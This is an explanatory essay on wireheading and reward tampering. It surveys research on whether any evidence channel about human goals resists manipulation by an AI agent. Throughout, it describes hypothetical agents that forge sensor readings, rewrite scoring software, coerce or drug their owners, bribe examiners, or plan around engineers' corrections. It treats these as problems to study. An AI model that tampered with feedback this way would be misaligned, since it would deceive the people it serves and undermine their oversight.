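# Whether Any Observation Channel About Human Goals Escapes the Wireheading Problem

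## Goals, signals about goals, and wireheading

In AI research, wireheading means getting a favourable signal by manipulating the signal or its source instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to indicate. The problem arises because nobody can give a machine a person's goals directly. The machine has to work from something it observes, such as a score, a spoken request or a record of last week's shopping, and a capable machine may be able to change any of these. Researchers disagree about whether choosing better evidence, or using it better, would eliminate the problem.

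### A household assistant

A robot that keeps a kitchen in order for its owner can illustrate the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The robot is the agent, and washing a pan or ordering milk is an action. Actions change the state of the house, such as which shelves are full and which pans are dirty. The robot never sees the whole state. It receives observations, such as camera images and the owner's voice. Every evening, an app uses a kitchen camera and the owner's taps on a thumbs-up button to compute a score for the day between 0 and 1. This score is the reward. A policy is a rule for picking the robot's next action from what it has observed so far. A standard reinforcement-learning agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

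The principal is the person or group whose goals the agent should serve, here the robot's owner. An intent channel is any route by which evidence of those goals reaches the robot, including the score, the owner's speech, her habits and her shopping lists.

The score an agent receives can differ from what its owner wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives and optimises.

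### Rats, levers and reward signals

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in 1969 for people who stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an implant. Scientists had already done experiments of this kind on rats.

Those experiments began with a surgical error. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University with little training in physiology, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but hit a spot much further forward, according to his former student Norgren (2015) in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. The rat kept going back to the corner where it had last felt the current. In his own account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds says he then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and set it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat would receive the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go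 to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever that sent current into an electrode in their brains. The lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for thirty minutes, so that the experimenters could compare the rates of pressing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes their conclusion that with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, the control over the animal's behaviour was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments.

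Retellings often go further. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The measurements in Olds's *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) are less uniform. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain showed signs of satiation. An animal that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. However, well-fed rats tolerated more painful foot shocks to reach the brain stimulation than hungry rats did to reach food.

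Olds thought that the current excited cells which normally pass on the effects of food and other natural rewards. This is why the experiment became a model for wireheading in machines. Food ordinarily raises the signal, but the wire raises it without food, and the rat's behaviour follows the signal. The model is loose, because the experimenters built the lever and the rat only had to press it, whereas the worry about machines is that an agent will find or make a lever its designers never planned.

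*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the standard example. A chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program can raise its score only by playing better. A sufficiently capable one could alter its own sensors so that they always register 1, regardless of how the games turn out.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, turn this into a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action available in every state always earns 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Then tampering is worth at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than any honest action, because an honest action loses at least that much immediately and no later rewards can beat collecting 1 at every step. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future.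 The proof assumes that such an action exists, which an engineer would want to verify, and leaves open whether a learning system would discover it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) likewise observes that in most of this literature, exploiting the channel is the best policy under the given reward, but it remains uncertain whether agents find the exploit.

The household robot could rewrite the app's scoring program so that every day earns a 1, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. It could also leave the program alone and tape a photograph of a spotless kitchen in front of the camera, which corrupts the information the program uses. Both are tampering because they change an intent channel so that what the agent observes no longer reflects the principal's goals in the way the designers intended. Wireheading is tampering that scores better under the agent's own objective.

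Suppose instead that the app rewards bare counters and the robot piles every dirty dish into the oven. The camera and the program both work as designed, but the app measures the wrong thing. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, a broader term that also covers the dishes in the oven. They distinguish wireheading from cases like the oven because the remedies differ. A better scoring rule would fix the oven case but not the photograph case.

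### The signal as target and the signal as evidence

So far the agent has been maximising the signal. A signal can also serve as evidence about something else, and that something else can be what the agent maximises. Everitt and Hutter write the two kinds of agent as two formulas for the value of an action $a$:

$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

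Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The function $u$ assigns a value to each state of the world. The reward maximiser uses the left-hand formula, which adds up expected readings. What they call a utility agent uses the right-hand formula, which does not contain the reading $r$.

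A robot's owner wants milk in the fridge, and there is none. The robot can go to the shop, where it succeeds nine times in ten, or it can hold a picture of milk in front of the fridge camera (an example from a footnote in Everitt and Hutter). If the robot's objective is the camera reading, the shop is worth 0.9 and the picture is worth 1. If the objective is milk in the fridge, the shop is worth 0.9 and the picture is worth 0, and the picture also keeps the robot from seeing whether there is milk. The camera and the robot's abilities are the same in both cases.

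Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe the same shift from the designer's side, using the example of a box that issues rewards. An agent whose task is to get high output from the box has a reason to take control of it. A second kind of agent predicts the outcomes of its plans and uses the box as it currently is to evaluate them. This agent will rate a plan to seize the box poorly, because the current box would not give that outcome a high reward. They report that an advanced reward maximiser will work against each of the many ways one can try to stop it from wireheading, whereas the second design eliminates the problem.

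Someone still has to write down $u$, and Everitt and Hutter point out that this is hard when the task is something like making people happy. If designers cannot state the goal, the agent has to learn it.

### Learning a hidden goal

A latent variable is a quantity that an observer cannot see but that affects what the observer does see. For the robot, the owner's goal is a latent variable, or latent goal. The robot starts with a prior, which gives each candidate goal a probability before the evidence comes in. It also needs a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if a given goal were the true one. Bayesian updating multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

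Say the owner wants her heavy frying pan either in the cupboard or out on the hob, and the robot's prior is 60 per cent for the cupboard and 40 per cent for the hob. The robot puts the pan in the cupboard, and she later takes it out, cooks, and leaves it on the hob. The chance of her doing this is 80 per cent if she prefers the hob and 20 per cent if she prefers the cupboard, since she might have been in a hurry. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the hob and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the cupboard. The robot's probability that she prefers the hob therefore rises from 40 per cent to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73 per cent.

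Now suppose the robot jammed the cupboard door after she took the pan out. She would then leave the pan on the hob whatever she preferred, so the likelihood is 1 under both goals and the posterior stays at 40 per cent. The pan on the hob looks the same as before, but the robot's observation model accounts for the jammed door. An observation model is the agent's assumption about how likely each piece of evidence is, given the principal's goal and the agent's own actions. A robot whose observation model left out the door would still move to 73 per cent.

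Researchers have built agents along these lines, and many use assistance games, two-player models in which human and machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot holds a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every human action. The likelihood depends on the person's whole policy, because the same gesture is different evidence when it comes from someone who acts differently. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), there are on the order of $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the goal is an arrangement of blocks that the human player can see and the assistant cannot. Houses have enough regular structure that the assistant can still infer something about the goal from the player's actions.

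### Reading the goal from elsewhere

Out-of-band inference means working out the principal's goals from evidence other than the reward signal. It is appealing because, if the reward can be corrupted, a robot could instead infer its owner's goals from what she says at breakfast, her old messages, or how she kept the kitchen before she had a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, is one worked-out version.

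There is also reason to distrust reward even when the sensors work. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to work out what a large reward stands for. The owner may have been pleased with the clean kitchen, but the agent may equally settle on the hypothesis that she was pleased by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

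*Embedded Agency* adds a more technical reason for hope, drawn from earlier work by Everitt and others on corruption functions. These functions turn the feedback a principal gave into the feedback the agent receives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that same state, so a state with a broken sensor produces its own high reward. If feedback about a state comes from other states, an agent can learn correct values even when some of the feedback is corrupt. For example, the owner's remark on Friday about Monday's kitchen does not depend on Monday's camera.

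One objection, which we can call the relocation argument, is that speech, behaviour and records also reach the agent through a world in which it acts. An agent that learns from them may therefore do best by altering them until they point to a goal that is easier to satisfy. In the words of *Embedded Agency*, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

According to the latent-goal argument, an agent has no motive to tamper with its observations if its objective is the principal's hidden goal itself and it treats every observation only as evidence of that goal. Forging a thumbs-up would not change what the principal wants and would leave the agent knowing less about it.

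### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims about wireheading: that the agent can influence every observation channel, that it has a motive to do so, and that it cannot learn the goal from what it observes.

A channel is influenceable if the agent's actions can change its output. A robot that lives in the house can change much of what it later sees and hears, including the output of the fridge camera, whichever of the two objectives it has.

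A motive requires more than ability. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event then increases its observed reward. For an agent that maximises something other than observed reward, the event must increase that instead. Both milk-fetching robots could hold up the picture, but only the one that maximised the camera reading would gain by doing so.

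Whether the agent can learn the goal depends on what information it receives, which is a separate question from whether it can influence the channel or has a motive to do so. A jammed cupboard door makes the owner's use of the frying pan worthless as evidence, but the agent may still learn from the owner's complaints about the pan. An agent with no motive to tamper, watching a channel that nobody has touched, can still fail to learn the goal. If each possible observation is equally likely under two goals, updating never changes the odds between them, and the agent ends with the odds its designers gave it. A proof that every channel can be influenced therefore does not yet establish the motive that the relocation argument needs. Even if that motive were proved absent, the agent might not arrive at the right goal.

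## Why every signal passes through the world the agent acts in

The claim that an agent can influence every intent channel rests on a short causal argument:

1. The agent acts in the world, and its actions change what the world is like afterwards.
2. The principal, the sensors, the wires and the computer that reads them are all parts of that world.
3. What an intent channel delivers depends on the condition of those parts.
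4. Therefore the agent's actions can change what any intent channel delivers.

The relocation argument adds that a capable agent will often gain by doing so, whichever channel replaces the reward.

*Embedded Agency* uses two characters to show what it means for an agent to be part of its world. Alexei is playing a video game that does not contain him. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, so no clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from the rest of the world. The household robot is in Emmy's position. For example, the phone that runs its scoring app may be lying on a counter it has to wipe.

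However, the argument has a gap, because two things can belong to the same world without either affecting the other. The robot cannot alter a conversation that its owner had last year, or a computer that its actions cannot reach. The conclusion follows only if some causal path leads from the agent's actions to a part of the channel before the channel delivers its signal. Such paths are easy to find in a shared house, but it is less clear whether designers can remove them all.

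### A model of corrupted feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) ask in *REALab* how to design agents that pursue an objective "when all feedback mechanisms for describing that objective are influenceable by the agent". They use "feedback" to mean any information that guides learning, including ratings, demonstrations and answers to questions.

Their model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, and a reward function. Here the reward function describes the task the principal intends. It serves only to evaluate the agent, which never sees it. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also sends a query $K_t$ to whoever provides feedback. Two equations then determine what it learns:

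$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t) \qquad\qquad \tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

The true feedback $D_{t+1}$ depends on the state $S_t$ and the query. The agent receives $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$, the output of the corruption function $c$, which also depends on the next state $S_{t+1}$.

Suppose the robot asks its owner how clean the kitchen is, and her honest rating is 0.4. If the robot leaves the app alone, the next state contains a working app and $c$ returns 0.4. If the robot rewrites the app while she is answering, the next state contains the rewritten app and $c$ returns 1. The robot's action is not an input to $c$, but it affects the result by changing $S_{t+1}$. The robot could also raise later ratings by washing the dishes. The owner wants this kind of influence, because it changes the true feedback $D$ and not how the app reports it.

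Ordinary reinforcement-learning theory assumes that $c$ always returns $D$ unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption.

The agent's designer chooses $\delta$, whereas $c$ comes with the environment. A designer who asks for demonstrations instead of ratings changes $\delta$, but the agent still receives the output of $c$. This is the formal basis of the relocation argument, but channels can still differ in how exposed they are. Kumar and colleagues describe a supervisor with inaccurate news sources, who may approve of things that a better-informed person would reject. These false beliefs don't affect the supervisor's bank balance, so a designer who switched from approval to the bank balance would reduce this particular corruption.

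The model covers more than faulty equipment. In the personal assistant example, $c$ represents the gap between what a user reports and the idealised preferences the user had before any manipulation. A robot that frightens its owner into pressing thumbs-up corrupts the feedback just as much as one that forges the button press. But the model assumes that the true feedback is accurate, so it leaves out cases like the dirty dishes in the oven.

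### Five channels and their weak points

An agent can influence a channel by acting on the person, the signal's transmission, or the machine that reads the signal. The table gives examples for the household robot.

| Channel | Acting on the person | Acting on the transmission | Acting on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward button | Pressure the owner into pressing it | Send a false button press | Overwrite the stored score |
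| Typed or spoken instruction | Give her misleading information before she decides | Block or alter her message | Change the speech-recognition program |
| Observed behaviour | Make one choice easier than another | Move or cover the camera | Edit the stored video |
| Sensors of the body or surroundings | Drug her so that she sleeps longer | Attach her step counter to a machine | Rewrite the sensor's software |
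| Brain signals | Stimulate her brain or give her a drug | Replace the signal from the electrode | Change the program that decodes it |

The reward button gives a number that a learning algorithm can use directly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as evidence about a reward function. But it cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A robot could therefore get more praise for the same work by keeping expectations low, without touching the button.

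An instruction can describe a goal in advance and cover situations that have not happened yet. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the agent can even ask about an action before taking it. The answer comes from a world that the action has not yet changed, although earlier actions may have. An agent can also influence feedback unintentionally during ordinary work. If an assistant enlarges the text on its user's screen to make it readable, parts of a feedback survey may become harder to notice, and the user's answers may change.

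Instructions also leave a lot unsaid. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), an agent receives a request such as "Prepare an apple", which allows several acceptable results. It chooses among them by inferring the relevant preference from a few recordings of earlier behaviour. Replacing reward with speech here adds a second channel, the recordings, which someone has to supply.

Behaviour can reveal preferences that people would not think to mention, and the owner does not have to stop cooking to rate anything. But the robot helps arrange the kitchen in which she chooses. Her choices are ambiguous even when the robot has not interfered. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that because people can have false beliefs and cognitive biases, several sets of preferences often fit the same few actions. An owner who walks past the good bakery may dislike its bread or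 not know it is open.

Physical sensors can record results instead of opinions about results. This helps when the principal is a poor judge of the agent's plans, but the measurement may depend on a large system that nobody can easily check. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and influences survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. They also imagine an AI trading firm that subtly changes how it calculates its profits. The owners could check the figures by regularly selling everything for cash, but this would be expensive, so they might lose a great deal before they noticed.

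A robot can affect even the signals from a person's brain implant, because her brain responds to what happens to her and the robot affects what happens to her. The implant might bypass her speech and behaviour by registering that she is pleased before she has said anything, but a decoding program first has to learn which patterns of activity mean that she is pleased, normally by comparing them with what she says or does. Any corruption of her speech or behaviour during that training can therefore end up in the decoder.

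### A test case: rewards from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes building rewards largely from measurements of an action's consequences in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. It objects to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. A person's own report can also count if it describes a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing.

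Silver and Sutton suggest letting users steer the agent through a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user types "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measurements from the environment as the lower-level one. This could allow a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of independent learning.

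Silver and Sutton come close to endorsing the premise that the principal and the channels are parts of the agent's world. They write that animals communicate through the same senses and movements they use for everything else, not through "a privileged channel". They see a safety benefit in agents that work like this, because such an agent could notice that its actions distress people and change course. If it had been told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

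In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) replies that a capable agent could exploit all these rewards. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward for learning Spanish counts exam results, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. The agent could also force the user to exercise without end, which would be reward hacking without tampering, as with the dishes in the oven.

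Byrnes also considers a version of the proposal that Silver gave on a podcast. A system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would respond to signals of distress and happiness, and would change its combination of measurements when people became unhappy. Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes objects that if such signals are part of the reward, the agent can gain by forcing or modifying people to produce more signals of happiness.

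The two-level design is meant to be more sophisticated than a fixed formula. Byrnes, who warns that he may have misread a vague description, pictures two buttons on a wall marked "good" and "bad". Pressing them trains a small learning system that weights perhaps 100 measurements, and the main agent maximises the weighted result. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", because a better way of choosing among them does not help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can also treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the measurements as a means of maximising it, which would make the design a reward button again.

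Byrnes's examples show that the agent could influence the measurements and that an agent maximising them would have a reason to. They do not prove his broader claim that every possible combination is dangerous. He supports that claim with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can correct mistakes in time. Byrnes accepts that engineers can currently train an agent, watch it, and fix the reward when it misbehaves. He expects this to keep working for a while, but to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton's account of gradual correction works only if people notice the problem and can still change the reward, and they do not explain what would preserve either condition. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 blog post, makes the more basic objection that the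 proposal does not explain which observations should become rewards, or which should count for more when two conflict.

Byrnes also points out that many reinforcement-learning agents choose plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how good an outcome will be, which can differ from the actual reward. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which he describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. Such an agent might leave a reward signal alone even when it could seize it, or might alter the signal to protect the goals it has already learned. Knowing which measurements go into the reward is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will try to do with them.

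### Evidence from before the agent acted

The causal argument is weakest for evidence that predates the agent. Nothing a robot does today can change what its owner bought last year, though it may be able to change the file that lists her purchases if it has access to it. But if the designers train the robot on a copy of the file before switching it on, its actions cannot affect that evidence, so the claim that an agent can influence every channel is false in this case.

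The state of a house can also serve as a record of what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the fragile vase in the middle of the room. Since she has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

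Their algorithm calculates how likely the present state $s_0$ would be if Alice had a given reward function with parameters $\theta$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is a possible history of what Alice did before the robot arrived. The algorithm assumes that she usually chose actions that served her goals, with some randomness, and looks for the $\theta$ that best explains the result. As a simplified example, suppose that an owner who does not care about the vase has a 50 per cent chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and that one who cares never breaks it. If both are equally likely at first, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 67 per cent after one crossing and 97 per cent after five.

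In small simulated environments, a robot that used this method together with its instructions went around the vase. In another environment, without instructions, it found two apples in a basket and inferred that it should pick more. It also learned to put a new battery in a toy train, since Alice had evidently used one to keep the train running. Shah and colleagues compared this with a robot that avoided any departure from the initial state. That robot immediately broke the moving train to keep the train's position from changing.

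The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The robot then couldn't tell from her history whether she cared about the vase, and broke it on the way to its own destination. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided the vase.

No action by the robot can change $s_0$, so this evidence escapes its influence. But interpreting the evidence requires further knowledge and assumptions. In the experiments, the robot already knew how its actions and Alice's would change the environment, and the researchers chose by hand which features mattered. The robot also had to assume how long Alice had been acting. If it assumed far too long a period, it concluded that she cared little about apples, because she could have picked many more in that time.

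Shah and colleagues note that a robot cannot learn how a realistic environment works from a single snapshot. They suggest that it could learn this while acting and update the preferences it had inferred. The snapshot would stay the same, but the robot's interpretation of it would then depend on observations that the robot can influence. Shah and colleagues also found that the inferred preferences tend to favour leaving things as they are, which can conflict with a new instruction. They suggest, among other options, telling Alice about such conflicts and asking her what she wants, but her answer would arrive through a live channel.

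### Training offline and cutting the connection

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on data collected earlier. Kumar and colleagues accept that this may remove or severely limit opportunities for tampering, but they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. Suppose the designers train the household robot on recordings from January and run it in February without further learning. Its actions cannot affect the January recordings. But if they train it again in March on recordings from February, its own actions will have helped produce the training data.

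If the designers stopped after January, the robot would never learn that its owner became a vegetarian in April. They could give it more old recordings, but these eventually run out. Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated another hundred million through its own practice. Their argument is about data that improves an agent's abilities, not evidence about goals. A robot might have no use for more human mathematics and still learn a lot from its owner's old messages. For learning goals, the more serious limitation of old recordings is that people change their minds and encounter new situations.

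Physical isolation cuts the causal path differently, by keeping feedback out of the agent's reach. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues considered agents in many existing reinforcement-learning systems unable to influence their feedback. A program playing a simulated game could not alter its reward from inside the game, and engineers often kept a robot in one area and the computers that calculated its reward in another. In their model, no state the agent could reach made $c$ return anything other than $D$. The causal argument fails for such a system as long as the separation holds.

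A barrier between an agent and its feedback might not hold, for several reasons. A robot that stacks boxes can work without meeting its supervisor, whereas an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, so the work itself gives it a way to influence the rating. An agent that issues broad instructions to other software may affect far more of the world with one action than an agent that moves a single joint. And a more capable agent will find ways around the barrier that its designers overlooked. Byrnes argues that relying on containment sets people against agents that keep becoming more competent and inventive. These reasons don't prove that every barrier must fail. The claim that barriers will fail is a prediction about engineering, and it is more plausible for an assistant with broad access to the world than for a chess program.

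Signed messages protect one part of the route. If the robot's owner signs her instructions digitally, the recipient can check that they came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed them since. The robot might still delay a message, prevent her from sending one, or give her false information before she signs, in which case the signature would still be valid. The program that checks signatures also runs on a computer, and the robot may be able to change that program. As Kumar and colleagues point out, tampering with the process that produces feedback is no different from corrupting its output each time if the agent receives the same thing.

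### What follows from influence

The causal argument therefore shows that an agent can influence a channel whenever some causal path leads from its actions to what the channel delivers. Nearly every live channel between a person and an assistant that works with them meets this condition. The argument does not apply to evidence the agent took in before it first acted, or to feedback behind a barrier that holds.

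The argument does not show that the agent has a motive to tamper. The model of corrupted feedback specifies the states, the actions, the principal's reward function and the corruption function $c$, but not what the agent is trying to maximise. Two agents with different objectives can therefore face the same $c$. In the simulations by Kumar and colleagues, for example, one agent learned from rewards and tampered with its feedback, while another learned by imitation and did not.

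An agent can still learn from a signal it influences. Suppose the robot has accidentally damaged the app, which now reports every rating 0.2 too low. If the robot knows this, it can add 0.2 to recover the owner's rating. But if designers can assume nothing about the corruption, no learning method is guaranteed to find the right goal.

An agent that treats feedback as evidence of a hidden goal makes such assumptions in its observation model. Kumar and colleagues compare $c$ with the likelihood in Bayesian learning, since both relate the true feedback to what the agent observes. The designer has to choose the likelihood in advance because the agent never sees the true reward, so it cannot learn from data how that reward relates to its observations. Many common likelihoods also leave out the current state of the world, such as a jammed cupboard door. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the likelihood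 is wrong, an agent may still exploit the difference between the goal it has inferred and the real one.

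## Proofs of what no stream of observations can settle

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove the claim that unrestricted corruption leaves no guarantee of learning the right goal. Their corrupt-reward decision process, an older and simpler relative of Kumar and colleagues' model, adds a corruption function $C$ to a Markov decision process whose true reward function $\dot R$ takes values between 0 and 1. In state $s$ the agent observes

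$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The corruption depends on where the agent is. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C$ returns 1 there whatever the true reward is, but may return the true reward in other rooms.

They measure failure by regret, which is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The worst-case regret of a policy is the largest regret it could suffer in any environment the agent has not ruled out. Suppose the agent can rule out no true reward function and no corruption function. Then every policy $\pi$, from any starting state $s_0$ and over any number of steps $t$, satisfies

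$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of possible environments. The most careful learner can guarantee to do no better than halve the worst-case loss of the worst policy there is.

A two-state example shows why. A robot can spend each day in the kitchen or the garden, and its app reports 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden.

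| Place | Reading | True reward if the app is right | True reward if the app reverses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot gets the same readings whether the app is right or reverses everything, so it behaves the same in both cases. If it spends a fraction $x$ of its days in the kitchen, it earns an average of $x$ a day in the first case and $1-x$ in the second. These sum to 1, so one of them is at most 1/2. A robot that knew the truth would earn 1 a day, so this robot loses at least 1/2 a day in one of the cases. Splitting its time equally limits the loss to 1/2 a day in both, and no other policy has a better guarantee.

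The general proof builds such a twin for every environment. It replaces the true reward $\dot R$ with $1-\dot R$ and the corruption $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so every reading stays the same, but the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at each step. For the environment with the widest gap between the best and the worst policy, any policy's regret averaged over that environment and its twin is half the gap, so its regret in at least one of them is at least half the gap.

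Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the reading has no connection with the truth. The theorem holds for agents of any intelligence, with any amount of data and whatever their motives. The robot in the kitchen has not touched the app and need not want to. For the relocation argument, the theorem shows that adding an equally unconstrained channel would not help, but not that a robot will usually do badly. A robot whose prior favours working apps would go to the kitchen and, if most apps work, would usually be right, though its observations could not improve on that prior.

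### An honest learner that still fails

Designers usually know more than the theorem assumes. They may be confident, for instance, that at most $q$ states give false readings. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption and also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

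They put two agents into such environments. One maximises the observed reward. The other, which they call the CR agent, maximises expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence about it, as the latent-goal argument recommends. They regard assistance games as one approach to building such agents. Yet if two or more states can be corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of such states. With ten of them, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

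The construction again relies on environments that look alike. Suppose the CR agent explores ten rooms and settles in the one whose reading it takes as the best sign of a high true reward. In another house with the same ten readings, that room is really worth 0.1 and the room with the lowest reading is really worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, which the assumption permits. The agent receives the same evidence, so it settles in the same room and gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the room worth 1.

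This agent never tries to raise a reading, so removing the motive to tamper is not enough to make an agent learn the right goal. The proof does, however, require the corruption to be exactly where the agent will go. If corrupt rooms were scattered at random, this would happen only by bad luck. But in the shower example, the false reading attracts a reward maximiser, so chance cannot be relied on to keep it away.

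One of the paper's remedies is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the states with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. In the same easy environments, if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent gives up some reward to get this guarantee, which weakens when the agent cannot stay in a good state.

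### How many sources are enough

Everitt and colleagues also formalise decoupled feedback, as when the owner comments on Friday about Monday's kitchen. An agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s', \hat R_s(s')\rangle$, where $s'$ is some state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is its reported reward. The report can be false only if $s$, the state in which the agent receives it, is corrupt.

In the kitchen and garden example, the robot hears in both places that the kitchen is worth 1 and the garden 0. If at most one place is corrupt, the robot can be sure of these values, because any others would require both places to be corrupt. With ordinary rewards, it would hear about the kitchen only in the kitchen and about the garden only in the garden. Either reading could be false, but not both, so the robot could exclude only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards.

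Two sources are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the robot could not tell which to believe. If at most $q$ places are corrupt, a guarantee requires every state to have either a report from a place known to be safe or reports from more than $2q$ places. With $2q+1$ reports, at least $q+1$ are true, so the majority is right. One corrupt place therefore requires three sources, and ten require 21. Under these conditions, the average loss per step of the CR agent, which did so badly before, approaches zero in the long run.

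The proof uses an agent that moves at random to show that some policy learns the true rewards in a finite but possibly long expected time. With 100 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 20 trillion steps. A more directed agent would need far fewer, but the theorem shows only that such learning is possible and does not describe a practical training method.

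Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several channels. Ordinary reward meets it only if there is no corruption. A person's actions mostly reveal the value of states she can reach soon, so an agent may have too few places from which to learn about a given state. Stories do better, since they can describe almost anything and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations also do well if the agent receives them in a secure laboratory. Everitt and colleagues think agents that combine several kinds of evidence are probably safest, and they point out that people also learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

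The impossibility theorem has a proven way out, which uses the sort of out-of-band evidence dismissed in the relocation argument. But someone has to guarantee $q$, which counts states rather than devices. A robot that rewrites its own speech-recognition program will hear false reports wherever it goes, so a single act can put it into a part of the environment where every source is corrupt. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that learns from stories and finds a state in which all of them are about its own greatness. The agent cannot work out $q$ from the reports either, because a world in which every source is sound can look the same as one in which they are all consistently wrong.

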